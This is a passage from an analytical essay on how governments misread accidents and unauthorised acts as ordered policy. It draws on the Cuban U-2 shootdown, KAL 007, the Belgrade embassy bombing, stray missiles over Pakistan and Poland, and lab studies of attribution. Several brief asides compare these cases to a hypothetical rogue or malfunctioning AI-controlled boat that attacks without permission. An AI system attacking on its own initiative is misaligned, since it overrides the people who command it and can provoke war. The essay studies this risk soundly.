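On the twelfth day of the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet battery in eastern Cuba fired two missiles at an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. President Kennedy and his advisers, a group known as ExComm, heard the news that afternoon. Kennedy was secretly taping the meeting, so we have a record of what they said before anyone knew how the crisis would end.

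*The Kennedy Tapes* (1997), edited by Ernest May and Philip Zelikow, contains transcripts of the White House discussion after a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 over Cuba on 27 October 1962. Kennedy called the attack an escalation by the other side and spoke of a change in Soviet orders. He asked how to square it with Khrushchev's letter of the night before, which had seemed to offer a way out. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, did not know how to interpret it. Alexis Johnson, a State Department official, said that an undisciplined Cuban gun crew might open fire, but that for a Russian crew at a missile site to do so was "not any accident".

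Johnson was right that it was no accident, but Moscow had not ordered it. Soviet forces in Cuba had instructions to fire only if the Americans attacked. In *One Minute to Midnight* (2008), the journalist Michael Dobbs reconstructed the events from Soviet documents and veterans' accounts. Many Soviet officers expected an American attack within hours, and that morning Cuban gunners had begun firing at low-flying American planes on Fidel Castro's orders. Anderson's U-2 was photographing Soviet positions. The air defence commander, General Stepan Grechko, could not reach his superior, General Issa Pliyev, so he gave the order himself. The Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, afterwards told Pliyev that shooting down the plane had been too hasty, because a peaceful agreement was taking shape.

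Grechko resembles the fleet commander in the patrol boat case who attacks without permission, though he seems to have thought the situation required it. His purpose, trained crew and good aim did not help ExComm tell his decision from one by Khrushchev, just as the coordination of the three boats would not help State B tell an attack by a rogue AI from one that was ordered.

Malinovsky had reported to Khrushchev that a Soviet missile regiment shot down the U-2, but in a letter to Castro on 28 October Khrushchev wrote that "you" had shot it down. He may have missed the detail or preferred to blame the Cubans. Castro replied that he took responsibility for the orders he had given his own gunners, and that the Soviet command could tell Khrushchev more about the U-2.

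ExComm's inference was reasonable. Soviet crews had let earlier U-2 flights pass, the Soviet armed forces had a reputation for strict control, and the missiles were too complicated for a lone soldier to fire. When a disciplined force suddenly changes its behaviour, it usually has new orders. The advisers did not know that a Soviet general had been out of reach, or that Soviet forces had spent the night waiting for an invasion. Their mistake fits Jervis's observation in *War and Misperception* that decision-makers surprised by unwelcome behaviour usually think they have misread the other state's motives rather than the situation it faced.

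The misreading nearly led to an American attack. Four days earlier ExComm had agreed that if a missile site shot down a U-2, American planes would destroy that site. This would have killed Soviet soldiers in retaliation for an attack Khrushchev had not ordered. Kennedy decided to wait. That evening his brother Robert met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and, according to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, told him that the loss of the plane had put the president under strong pressure to return fire. Khrushchev agreed the next morning to remove his missiles. He had other reasons to settle, including a private American promise about missiles in Turkey, but the shooting probably made both leaders more anxious to end the crisis, and the Americans' misreading of it may even have done some good.

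On the same day another U-2 pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, strayed over Siberia while flying from Alaska to the North Pole to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights had kept him from navigating properly by the stars. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and the United States sent up fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles to protect him. Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided back to Alaska. Kennedy reacted by saying that there is always some son of a bitch who doesn't get the word, as the State Department official Roger Hilsman recalled it.

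The American plane's flight into Soviet airspace looked far worse from Moscow than a navigation error. In his letter to Kennedy of 28 October, Khrushchev pointed out that his forces might easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber. He had grounds to infer a plan, but he only asked whether the flight was a provocation, and in the same letter he agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy replied that the pilot had made a serious navigational error and promised precautions, and Khrushchev let the matter rest.

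### Korean Air Lines 007

A Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean Boeing 747 near the island of Sakhalin on 1 September 1983, killing all 269 people on board. The airliner had left Anchorage for Seoul, drifted far off its route, and crossed the Soviet peninsula of Kamchatka and then Sakhalin, both of which had important military bases.

Each superpower accused the other of acting on purpose. In a televised address on 5 September, President Reagan called the attack a crime against humanity and argued that any pilot would have recognised a 747 as a civilian airliner. Soviet officials did not at first admit to the attack. On 9 September Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet general staff, told reporters that the flight had been a deliberate and carefully planned intelligence operation. Later that month the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called it a provocation organised by American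 special services.

Both accusations were largely wrong. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, reopened its investigation after Russia handed over the flight recorders, and reported in 1993. It concluded that the crew had probably left the autopilot holding a constant compass heading instead of following the navigation computer. They failed to notice for more than five hours. ICAO also found that Soviet air defence commanders had assumed the intruder was an RC-135, a type of American reconnaissance plane that had been flying off Kamchatka that night, and had not made every effort to identify the aircraft.

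The Soviet commanders' conversations published by ICAO show how they reached their conclusion. One general wanted to check whether the plane might be civilian. Another, Anatoly Kornukov, answered, "What civilian?" He concluded that it was not, because it had flown over Kamchatka and had not identified itself. The fighter pilot, Gennady Osipovich, told interviewers in the 1990s that he had seen rows of windows and flashing lights but had not told his controllers that the plane was a civilian type. He reasoned that a civilian plane could be put to military use.

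US Air Force intelligence officers came close to the truth within days, according to Seymour Hersh's *The Target Is Destroyed* (1986). They concluded that the Soviets had probably not known they were attacking an airliner. Benjamin Fischer, a CIA historian, wrote in *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) that the US intelligence agencies eventually agreed on this, but the official American position never changed. Reagan's public certainty is therefore a poor guide to what his government knew. In his memoirs he even considered that the attack might have been a mistake. That possibility also frightened him, because a Soviet officer who could confuse an airliner with a military plane might make a worse error with a nuclear weapon.

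The American accusation is also a doubtful example of Hypothesis 9. Soviet rules allowed regional commanders to destroy military intruders, so the attack was closer to an ordered act than to a mutiny, even though Soviet political leaders learned of it afterwards. Washington was right to hold the Soviet state responsible for the order, but it publicly misstated what the people who gave the order believed. It made the error described in Hypothesis 11, assuming that the harm done was the harm intended.

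The Soviet accusation fits Hypothesis 9 much better. Three tired men and an autopilot setting produced a flight path that looked like a spy mission, and Soviet leaders took it for a plan directed from Washington. They also said this in private. In secret memoranda from late 1983, which President Boris Yeltsin released in 1992, the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, and the head of the KGB, Viktor Chebrikov, told Andropov that American special services had carefully organized the flight. They thought the Americans would learn about Soviet air defences if the plane got through and could start a worldwide campaign against the Soviet Union if it did not, so neither outcome could have counted against their theory.

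By then Soviet divers had secretly recovered the flight recorders, and Soviet specialists had studied them. Ustinov and Chebrikov advised Andropov to keep the recorders hidden, partly because the West could use the tapes to show that the fighter had not tried to reach the airliner by radio. The two men had the best evidence anyone held about the flight, yet they still reported a plot. They also had the most to lose from any other conclusion, since Ustinov's forces had killed 269 civilians.

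Andropov said the affair had dispelled any remaining illusions about the Reagan administration, and Washington stepped up its campaign against Soviet conduct. But relations were already very bad, with new American missiles due to arrive in Europe that autumn, and it is hard to name a decision that either side would have made differently if it had believed the other had made a mistake.

Of the four cases, this one most resembles an AI malfunction. An automatic system followed its settings, people failed to supervise it, and a watching government found the result too purposeful to be an error. The autopilot held the plane on a steady course over two sensitive areas, as one would also expect a spy to do.

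### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than 20 other people.

The US government apologized and called the embassy bombing a mistake. In July, George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told a congressional committee that the CIA had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency a few hundred metres away. An officer who had only the street address estimated the location from the numbering of parallel streets, a method unfit for aiming bombs. Later checks should have caught the error, but the databases of places not to bomb still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. One intelligence officer doubted that it was the right building and tried to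 raise the alarm, but the attack went ahead. The procurement headquarters was the only target in the war that the CIA had proposed on its own. In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

Chinese leaders rejected this account. Within hours, the government condemned the attack as barbaric. It also allowed large protests outside American diplomatic buildings and suspended military contacts and talks on arms control and human rights. President Jiang Zemin did not take a call from President Clinton until 14 May. In June an American envoy, Thomas Pickering, flew to Beijing with a detailed explanation, and Chinese officials told him it was unconvincing. They found it hard to believe that a country with such advanced intelligence and weapons would use an out-of-date map.

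It is less certain what the leaders believed in private. A writer using the name Zong Hairen published what he presented as an inside account of the leadership's 1999 discussions. In this account, senior leaders meeting the day after the bombing treat it as deliberate, and Li Peng, the former premier, describes it as part of a plot against China. Historians cannot check the account against the original minutes, and Zong's sources had interests of their own. The public record does not show whether the leadership thought that Clinton had ordered the attack or that someone in the Pentagon or the CIA had acted without him. The difference matters for Hypothesis 9 because, if an American officer had knowingly chosen the embassy without permission, the attack would have been intentional even though the government had not ordered it.

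Some people outside China also doubted the American explanation. In October 1999 the British newspaper *The Observer* and the Danish newspaper *Politiken* reported, citing unnamed NATO officers, that NATO had bombed the embassy on purpose because the embassy was relaying radio signals for the Yugoslav army. American and British ministers denied it. *The New York Times* investigated and reported in April 2000 that it had found a long series of errors and no evidence of a deliberate attack.

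An accident is the more likely explanation. The American account includes embarrassing details that a cover story could have left out, and a deliberate attack on China would have gained Washington little and done it considerable harm. But most of the evidence comes from the agency under suspicion, and Chinese officials have never accepted that explanation. When Xi Jinping visited Belgrade on the 25th anniversary, he wrote in a Serbian newspaper that NATO had flagrantly bombed the embassy, and he did not mention a mistake.

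The political damage was mostly short-lived. The United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the building, while China paid $2.87 million for damage to American diplomatic property. By November the two countries had agreed on terms for China to join the World Trade Organization. The Chinese government may have believed the bombing was deliberate and decided that trade mattered more. It may also have thought from the start that an accident was possible, and seen advantages in not saying so while crowds were in the streets.

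### How much such cases can prove

Historians remember these four incidents because of the accusations that followed. Jervis saw this as a general weakness in the study of misperception, because scholars are drawn to conflict and so know little about how accurately states perceive each other when relations are peaceful. He suspected that harmony owes more to routine and tight constraints than to accurate perception. If he was right, governments also misread each other in calm times, but those errors go unrecorded. The sample also leaves out cases in which a government accepted that an accident had happened. Maultsby's flight would be almost forgotten if it had not taken place on the same day as Anderson's. We therefore cannot estimate from these four cases how often governments make this mistake.

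A second difficulty is finding out what leaders believed. Jervis pointed out that historians have to separate a statesman's true beliefs from those he wants others to think he holds. American statements about the airliner illustrate this problem. Jervis added that some people have no clear perception at first and develop one to fit what they have already done. The Soviet memoranda may be an example, because Moscow had defended the attack before anyone there had examined the recorders, and after that it needed the flight to have been a spy mission. Even secret documents may therefore be insincere, since officials also have reasons to mislead their own superiors.

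Jervis thought that a state's intentions may be impossible to determine even afterwards, with every relevant record open. The political scientist Jack Levy, according to a reader's notes (2021) on his article *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983), thought that war tests beliefs about military strength but that nothing comparable tests beliefs about intentions. Leaders often have no settled plan and act as events develop. An observer who sees a fixed plan has then misperceived them, even if no document ever shows what they intended. Bismarck perhaps had no settled plan for Samoa. He wanted German dominance if it came without much trouble, and disowned his consul when pursuing it risked a quarrel with the United States. The question of whether German policy was aggressive in January 1889 may therefore have no answer, because he may not have decided.

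Scholars also disagree about whether a misperception is a belief that was false or one that was unreasonable at the time. According to the reader, Levy preferred to ask whether the belief was correct. But he counted an incorrect estimate of military strength as a misperception only if leaders had ignored the uncertainty, if psychological, institutional or cultural influences had distorted the estimate, or if it was grossly wrong in a way that bad luck does not explain.

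These three conditions also work tolerably well for judgments of intention. Kennedy's advisers were wrong about the U-2, but they said openly that they could not make sense of it, and their guess followed from what they knew. It is hard to fault them on any of the three conditions. Ustinov and Chebrikov do much worse. They expressed no doubt, their institutions had an obvious stake in the answer, and they kept to it even after they had the flight recorders. The Chinese leadership cannot be judged this way because its reasoning is mostly unknown and its conclusion, though probably false, is still disputed.

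Levy warns in his notes that if State A wrongly thinks State B hostile, arms itself and so provokes B, B's later hostility seems to confirm the original belief. He argued that anyone drawing conclusions about causes must first establish when the belief was held and judge whether it was accurate at that time. In Samoa, German naval commanders were preparing for large operations in early 1889 while American warships were on their way. In March, two hostile squadrons were at anchor in the harbour, partly because of what Cleveland and others had concluded in January about the December fighting. Anyone who looked only at the harbour in March might conclude that Cleveland had been right.

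Showing that a misreading changed anything is harder still, because nobody can observe what leaders would have done with correct information. Levy also warned that a crisis can produce both the hostile belief and the hostile act, in which case the belief need not have caused the act. The autumn of 1983 seems to be an example. Both governments already expected the worst of each other, and that expectation may explain both their accounts of the airliner and what they did next.

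The U-2 over Cuba is the strongest of the four cases because it alone combines good evidence of what leaders believed with good evidence of what had happened. The tapes captured the American leaders' views within hours, in a private meeting that most of the advisers did not know was being recorded. According to both Soviet participants and Soviet documents, Moscow had not ordered the attack. The case also fits Hypothesis 9, since everybody in ExComm knew whose missiles they were and the doubt was about who had decided to fire. The Soviet reading of the Korean airliner comes second. The flight recorders showed what had happened, but the men who reported a plot were protecting themselves, so their reports are weaker evidence of what they believed.

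Even so, the U-2 case is better evidence of an error than of a bias, because a careful observer with the same information would probably also have thought that Moscow had changed its orders. The case does show that able people with time to talk can mistake a local officer's decision for a superpower's policy while deciding whether to bomb. Such a belief need not determine what they do, since Kennedy held his fire without ever learning that Khrushchev had not ordered the shootdown.

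## Cases in which governments accepted an accident or wrongly saw a divided rival

Governments do not always mistake accidents for policy. Pakistan did not retaliate when an Indian missile landed on its territory, and Poland concluded within a day that a missile that killed two of its citizens was not a deliberate attack. Some leaders have also made the opposite error, blaming a rival's subordinates for decisions its ruler had made. Both kinds of case suggest that the tendency to see central planning is not universal.

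### An Indian missile in Pakistan, March 2022

At 6:43 pm on 9 March 2022, Pakistan's air force detected a fast-moving object over India that suddenly turned towards Pakistan, according to a Pakistani military statement issued the next day and reproduced in Indian Defence Industries' *Accidental Firing of BrahMos* (2022). The object was an unarmed BrahMos, a cruise missile that India had developed with Russia, and it came down near the town of Mian Channu, about 120 kilometres inside Pakistan. *India Accidentally Fires Unarmed Missile into Pakistan* (Gluck, 2022) reports that the missile damaged civilian property but killed nobody, and that Pakistan condemned the launch but did not appear to threaten retaliation publicly.

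India gave no public explanation until 11 March, when its defence ministry blamed "a technical malfunction" during routine maintenance (Kimball, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*). Pakistan had already held back for two days, so India's explanation cannot be why it did so at first. Bloomberg later reported, citing unnamed people, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but stopped because its first assessment suggested that something was wrong.

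The evidence available that evening pointed strongly to an accident. One unarmed missile had hit nothing of military value, and no second missile followed. Suppose half of accidental launches would look like this, but only one ordered attack in 200. The evidence would then be 100 times as likely after an accident as after an ordered attack, so a Pakistani general who began 95% sure that any Indian missile was an ordered attack should have ended about 16% sure. It also helped that a ceasefire in Kashmir, which the two armies had renewed a year earlier, had kept the border fairly quiet.

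Pakistan's response is a better example of restraint under doubt than of a government believing its rival. Its national security adviser, Moeed Yusuf, publicly asked whether the launch had been inadvertent or "something more intentional", and the government demanded a joint investigation, which India did not grant.

India's first explanation was also wrong, or at least incomplete. In August the Indian air force dismissed three officers whom it held primarily responsible (Janes, 2022). The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* adds that an inquiry found they had departed from standard procedures. When one of them challenged his dismissal, a government lawyer told the Delhi High Court that the launch could have led to war. The lawyer was defending a severe punishment and had reason to stress the danger.

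The explanation for the launch changed from a malfunction to human error, but neither explanation meant that anyone had ordered it. In the patrol boat case, State A might likewise blame the software on the first day and a technician six months later. State B could easily take the new explanation as proof that the first was a lie, although A's leaders may have spoken before they knew the cause.

### Przewodów, November 2022

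On 15 November 2022, during one of the largest Russian missile attacks on Ukraine until then, a missile hit a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village about six kilometres from the Ukrainian border, and killed two men. The Associated Press, citing a US intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, but later withdrew the story. President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine blamed Russia and called the strike a significant escalation.

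Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, said that night he had no conclusive evidence of who had fired the missile. President Biden, who was at a summit in Indonesia, said its path made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day Duda said it was very probably a Ukrainian air defence missile that had missed its target, and that nothing suggested an intentional attack on Poland. NATO's secretary general agreed, but said Russia was ultimately responsible because it had attacked Ukraine. Poland considered asking for formal consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty but decided it did not need to.

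Two people had died, so restraint does not require low damage. Technical evidence and allies mattered much more here. NATO's radar had followed the missile, investigators recovered pieces of it, and the United States and Poland quickly came to the same view. They did so without a confession, since Zelensky at first insisted the missile was not Ukrainian.

However, the case is a weak test of Hypothesis 9. Once Poland knew the missile was Ukrainian, it had almost no reason to wonder whether Kyiv had ordered the strike, because Ukraine depended on Polish help and had nothing obvious to gain by bombing a Polish farm. If the missile had been Russian, Poland would still have had to determine whether Moscow had aimed it at Poland, a harder question that it soon faced.

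### Drones over Poland, September 2025

About 20 Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9 September 2025, again during a large attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch fighters shot some of them down, the first time NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones over allied territory. Nobody died. This time Poland asked for Article 4 consultations, and NATO soon began a new operation to strengthen its eastern air defences.

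Allied leaders then disagreed in public. Prime Minister Donald Tusk of Poland called it a large-scale provocation, and Boris Pistorius, the German defence minister, thought the drones had clearly been sent on that course. President Trump said it "could have been a mistake." Tusk answered that Poland also wished it had been a mistake, but that it was not. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, called Russia's conduct reckless whether it was intentional or not.

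Evidence supported both views. The drones came over several hours, some from Belarus, and some flew far into Poland, which would be odd for a single navigation fault. But many were cheap decoys without explosives, and Ukraine often jams the satellite signals that drones use to navigate. Belarus said the drones had gone off course, and Poland's top general confirmed that Belarus had warned Poland about them during the night. Russia's defence ministry denied planning to hit targets in Poland and offered to discuss the matter.

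The newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* later reported that a missile from a Polish F-16, not a drone, had wrecked a house in the village of Wyryki, but the public evidence about Moscow's purpose remained circumstantial. Russia may also have known that jammed drones would stray into Poland and sent them anyway, in which case it still would not have ordered the incursion.

Poland and its allies did not need to decide whether Russia had been testing them or had merely been careless. They had destroyed the drones that seemed dangerous, and their next step, better air defence, made sense either way.

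### How Poland's judgment changed in 2026

On 30 July 2026 a Russian Kh-101 cruise missile exploded in eastern Poland. YAC News' *Russian missiles hit Poland again, Tusk rejects any accident* (2026) reports that it flew about 100 kilometres into the country and left a crater ten metres wide. Tusk nevertheless saw no reason to think that Poland had been the target, according to The Irish Times' *Nato says it will ‘defend territory’ after Russian missile crashes in Poland* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Russian missile lands in Poland during Ukraine strikes* reported that he also said the missile had posed no direct threat and that Poland would have intercepted it had it flown on. Tusk was an opponent of the Kremlin and had called the drones of the previous September a provocation, so he was not simply applying a fixed rule about Russia.

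On 17 September, however, he warned parliament that Russia was planning attacks on countries that support Ukraine and would pretend they were accidental, to weaken NATO's will to respond, according to AsiaOne's *Poland warns Russia is planning drone or rocket strikes on NATO territory* (2026). He said his warnings were based on intelligence from NATO, Ukraine and the United States. Six days later a Russian helicopter crossed about 300 metres into Poland for 42 seconds. Poland's military command concluded that Russia was "once again testing the readiness of our air defense", according to Meduza's *Poland says Russian military helicopter violated its airspace* (2026). A pilot could also make such a crossing by mistake.

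On the morning of 20 November, three more missiles came down in southeastern Poland during another large attack on Ukraine, hurting nobody. Polish ministers at first thought one was a drone, but prosecutors established that all three were Kh-101s made within the previous two months at a plant near Moscow, as Notes From Poland's *Poland confirms three objects that struck its territory were all Russian missiles* (2026) reported. Tusk said it did not look like an accident. He and his defence minister pointed to the timing, since European forces preparing for a possible mission in Ukraine were exercising nearby, according to Meduza's *Trump says Putin launched a couple of small missiles into Poland* (2026).

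The timing is weaker evidence of an order than it seems. The exercise had already been running for 11 days, according to YAC News, so a stray missile on any of those days would have coincided with it. Polish ministers could also have seen a message in a summit, an anniversary or an arms delivery. If such events filled half of the autumn, half of all accidents would coincide with one. Even if Russia always timed its ordered strikes to match such events, the coincidence would be only twice as likely with an order as with an accident.

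The number of missiles may be better evidence, but its strength depends on why missiles go astray. *Russian missiles that fell in Poland were only weeks old* (Vivdych, 2026) cites the Polish commander as saying that Russia fired an estimated 72 Kh-101s that night. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of straying into Poland, three or more would do so on about one such night in 18,000. But the chances may not have been independent, because all three missiles came from the same plant in the same quarter and could have shared a manufacturing fault. They could also have shared a route-planning mistake or met the same jammer. Three strays would then be only a little more surprising than one. Similarly, AI-controlled boats that run identical software may all make the same mistake at the same moment, so a shared malfunction can look coordinated.

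Tusk may have had good reason to change his mind between July and November. He had new intelligence, and several incidents in four months are more suspicious than one. But expecting Russia to disguise its attacks as accidents makes real accidents harder to recognize, because a disguised attack would look accidental too. To guard against this, Polish analysts would have to say in advance which kinds of strike they would still accept as accidents.

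Russia's embassy "categorically" rejected any involvement rather than offering the excuse that Tusk had predicted, according to Notes From Poland's *Russia denies its missiles hit Poland* (2026). Trump, however, told Fox News that Putin had been landing drones and "a couple of little missiles" in Poland by mistake. Meduza presented this as a comment on the strike of 20 November, but YAC News dated it to the day before the strike, in which case Trump was talking about earlier incidents.

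It is also unclear how far other allies shared Tusk's view. YAC News reported him as saying they agreed these were not stray missiles, while Meduza reported him as saying they agreed the objects came from Russia, which is a much weaker claim. NATO called the landings a "grave violation" of airspace, according to PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026), but that does not imply they were deliberate.

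Poland still did not retaliate with force. It summoned the Russian ambassador, and when a Russian reconnaissance drone crossed the border on 23 November, commanders authorized a shootdown but did not fire, according to YAC News' *Russian drone crossed into Poland deliberately, Zalewski says* (2026).

### Stalin as a prisoner of the Politburo

In August 1942 Winston Churchill flew to Moscow to tell Joseph Stalin that Britain and the United States would not invade France that year. Their first meeting ended amicably, but the next night Stalin was insulting and accused the British of breaking their word. Churchill told his cabinet that Stalin's colleagues had probably taken the news worse than Stalin had, and perhaps had more power than people in London supposed. When Stalin sent an offensive message about Arctic convoys in October 1943, Churchill wrote to President Roosevelt that he hoped it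 came from the Soviet "machine" rather than from Stalin.

American officials had similar ideas. Edward Stettinius, Roosevelt's last secretary of state, recalled in *Roosevelt and the Russians* (1949) that many in his department blamed the worsening of Soviet behaviour after the Yalta conference of February 1945 on trouble Stalin had met at home. They supposed the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, thought he had conceded too much. In June 1948 President Truman told a crowd in Oregon that he liked "old Joe", but that Stalin was a prisoner of the Politburo and could not keep his agreements.

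Evidence from the Soviet archives counts against this theory. In 1999 the Russian historian Vladimir Pechatnov published messages that Stalin exchanged in late 1945 with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Many Western diplomats thought Molotov the more obstinate of the two, but the messages show Stalin taking the harder line on two questions. At a conference in London, Molotov had let France and China join the discussion of peace treaties with Germany's former allies. Stalin made him withdraw the concession, even though this helped to wreck the conference. Later that year Stalin attacked Molotov for relaxing the censorship of foreign journalists, and Molotov apologized abjectly.

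Churchill and Truman had some excuse, because Soviet politics were extremely secret and Stalin's manner did change from one night to the next. Stalin also encouraged the mistake. When he argued about Poland's border at Yalta, he said he could not return to Moscow if people there thought him a weaker defender of Russia than the foreign statesmen who had first proposed the line. If a negotiator seems to have angry colleagues, the other side may concede something to strengthen him against them.

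This is the clearest reverse error among these cases, but Churchill and Truman were explaining rude messages and broken agreements over several years, whereas the patrol boat case involved a single attack. The theory also did not make them trust Soviet policy in general. By the time Truman spoke in Oregon, his administration had already committed to containing the Soviet Union.

### Hu Jintao and the stealth fighter

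On 11 January 2011 China flew its J-20 stealth fighter in public for the first time, a few hours before President Hu Jintao met the US defense secretary, Robert Gates, in Beijing. Gates had come to rebuild military contacts that China had suspended a year earlier over American arms sales to Taiwan. When he asked about the flight, Hu and the other civilians at the meeting seemed unaware of it. Hu then told Gates that the test had been planned in advance and had nothing to do with the visit.

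Gates told reporters that he took Hu at his word. But a few days later in Tokyo, he spoke of signs of a disconnect between China's military and civilian leaders, and mentioned earlier incidents, including a 2007 missile test in which China destroyed one of its own satellites.

Hu almost certainly knew about the aircraft, because photographs of it on the runway had been circulating online for weeks, but he may not have known the test date. He could also have feigned surprise, though he had no obvious reason to want to look uninformed in front of his own officers. The simplest explanation is that Hu had approved the programme and left the test schedule to the air force. Someone in the air force may then have chosen the date to embarrass Gates or Hu, or without thinking of either.

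Scholars of the Chinese military mostly take a similar view of such incidents. James Mulvenon, in *Rogue Warriors?* (2007), considered whether Hu might have known of the anti-satellite programme in general but not of the test's timing or its likely effect abroad. Michael Swaine, in *China's Assertive Behavior, Part Three* (2012), found little evidence that the military made foreign policy on its own, but he did find poor coordination between the military and civilian officials over particular tests and patrols. Both relied largely on public sources, which reveal little about what Hu knew on a given day.

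An American who inferred from the J-20 flight that Chinese generals were defying Hu would therefore have gone too far, and so might one who inferred that Hu had staged it to humiliate Gates.

### The balloon over the United States

A Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, and an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. China said it was a civilian weather craft that the wind had blown off course. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, postponed a trip to Beijing until June. The day after Blinken left China, President Biden told donors in California that Xi Jinping had been upset because "he didn't know it was there". Biden added that the balloon was not supposed to be where it was, and that not knowing what had happened was a great embarrassment for dictators.

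Biden was trying to repair relations, so he had an obvious reason to find an innocent explanation, but he may also have been right. American officials had followed the balloon from its launch on the Chinese island of Hainan and thought that unusual winds might have carried it north. In September 2023 *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies had concluded that Chinese generals withheld information about the balloon from Xi until it was over the United States. According to the same report, Xi did not object to risky spying in general.

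So the path across Montana was probably not ordered, although the programme was. The public cannot inspect the intelligence behind this conclusion, and the officials who described it worked for an administration that wanted better relations. Still, the case should not count as a reverse error merely because the explanation was convenient.

### Why a leader might prefer to see a divided rival

Jervis is credited with suggesting that leaders who want good relations tend to blame the other side's subordinates for unwelcome acts. This would follow from his Hypothesis 1, which is about fitting new information into existing theories. A leader who has decided that the rival's ruler is a reasonable partner will usually find it less painful to blame an unreasonable act on a general or a committee than to give up that theory.

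Three of the cases fit. Churchill needed Stalin to keep fighting Germany, Gates wanted military contacts with China, and Biden wanted to resume talks with Xi. Truman fits less well, because he was still excusing Stalin in 1948, after he had largely given up on cooperation. One possible reason is that he had liked Stalin when they met at Potsdam in 1945.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, offers some support for this second explanation. It uses more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how American leaders judged Soviet intentions under Presidents Carter and Reagan, and how British leaders judged Nazi Germany's. The evidence best supported the view that leaders rely on their own expectations and on vivid information, such as impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies give more weight to counts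 of the adversary's weapons. All four of the men who suspected a divided rival had met the ruler they excused, which may have made it easier to blame generals they had never met.

Yarhi-Milo did not ask whether the leaders' judgments were correct, so her findings help explain how a personal impression could mislead a leader but don't show how often this happens. But she also expects leaders who are already suspicious of an adversary to explain away its reassuring acts, for example as attempts to deceive. A suspicious leader who met Hu might therefore have dismissed his surprise as acting.

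The suggestion is hard to test because the cause may run the other way. Churchill might have blamed Stalin's colleagues because he wanted the alliance to work, or he might have thought it could work because he believed Stalin's colleagues were causing the trouble. His telegrams would be the same in either case. A leader may also blame a rival's officials out of tact, as Bismarck perhaps did with the American consuls in Samoa.

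A better test would follow one leader whose wish for good relations changed while the rival's behaviour stayed the same. Tusk in 2026 is nearly the reverse case. He probably wanted good relations with Moscow no more in July than in November, yet he accepted an accident as the explanation in July and rejected one in November. New information or a new expectation must have changed his mind, so the wish for good relations is not the only influence on whether a leader accepts an accident.

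The restraint in Pakistan and Poland probably came more from a wish to avoid war than from a wish for friendship. Pakistan's government did not trust India's, but it had little to gain from answering an unarmed missile with an armed one. Trump may have had a different motive for excusing the incursions into Poland as mistakes, since he was seeking a settlement with Putin. He did not blame anyone under Putin for them.

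### What favours each error

Governments accepted an accident most readily when the act served no purpose of the rival and when they had their own evidence of what had happened, as in the Przewodów case. A nearby war also makes an accident easier to accept, because a government that knows dozens of missiles are flying close to its border can easily see how one might stray. But the war can also make a government too ready to accept an accident, since a rival who wanted to attack Poland and deny it would choose a night when many missiles were flying near the border.

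The mistaken belief that a rival is divided seems to require different conditions. The victim finds the rival's ruler useful, has met him often, and knows that he has colleagues but not how much power they have. In the Soviet case, the ruler also said things that supported the mistake.

Ignorance of a rival's politics can lead leaders to see too much central direction or too little. Jervis used it to explain why outsiders see too much, but Churchill, who also did not know how the Soviet government worked, saw too little. When leaders lack this knowledge, their judgment depends on what they already believe or want. This is evidence against centralization bias as a universal rule, but not against the claim that it is the more common of the two errors.

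Neither these cases nor the four in which governments saw a plan are a fair sample, so they cannot show how common each error is. The conditions also occurred together. The BrahMos was unarmed, killed nobody, flew alone and arrived during a ceasefire, so the case cannot show which of these facts Pakistan's response depended on.

The evidence for the reverse error is even weaker. Only the belief about Stalin was clearly mistaken. Gates and Biden may have been at least partly right, and the case of the Russian missiles in Poland is still disputed. If documents later show that Putin ordered the strikes of November 2026, leaders who called them accidents will have made the reverse error about an armed attack. None of the other cases shows a government excusing an armed attack that its rival's leaders had ordered.

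## Laboratory studies of how people infer intention

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms that could explain why a cabinet would infer an order that nobody gave, something the historical cases do not explain. They can test these mechanisms on events they arranged themselves, so they know the true cause. Most participants have been students judging strangers, so the results apply to State B's cabinet only if officials judging a rival state reason similarly.

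### Explaining behaviour by character

Edward Jones and Victor Harris ran the best-known early experiment at Duke University. According to Carleton College's teaching page *Jones & Harris (1967)*, 51 students each read a short essay for or against Fidel Castro, supposedly by another student, and estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (hostile to Castro) to 70 (favourable). The experimenters told some readers that the writer had chosen which side to take, and told others that an instructor had assigned it.

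| | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Instructor assigned the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

The assignment halved the gap, so readers took some account of it. But an instructor can assign either side to anyone, so the gap should have almost disappeared. Psychologists call this error correspondence bias. It is a form of dispositional attribution, which means explaining behaviour by the actor's character or aims rather than by circumstances.

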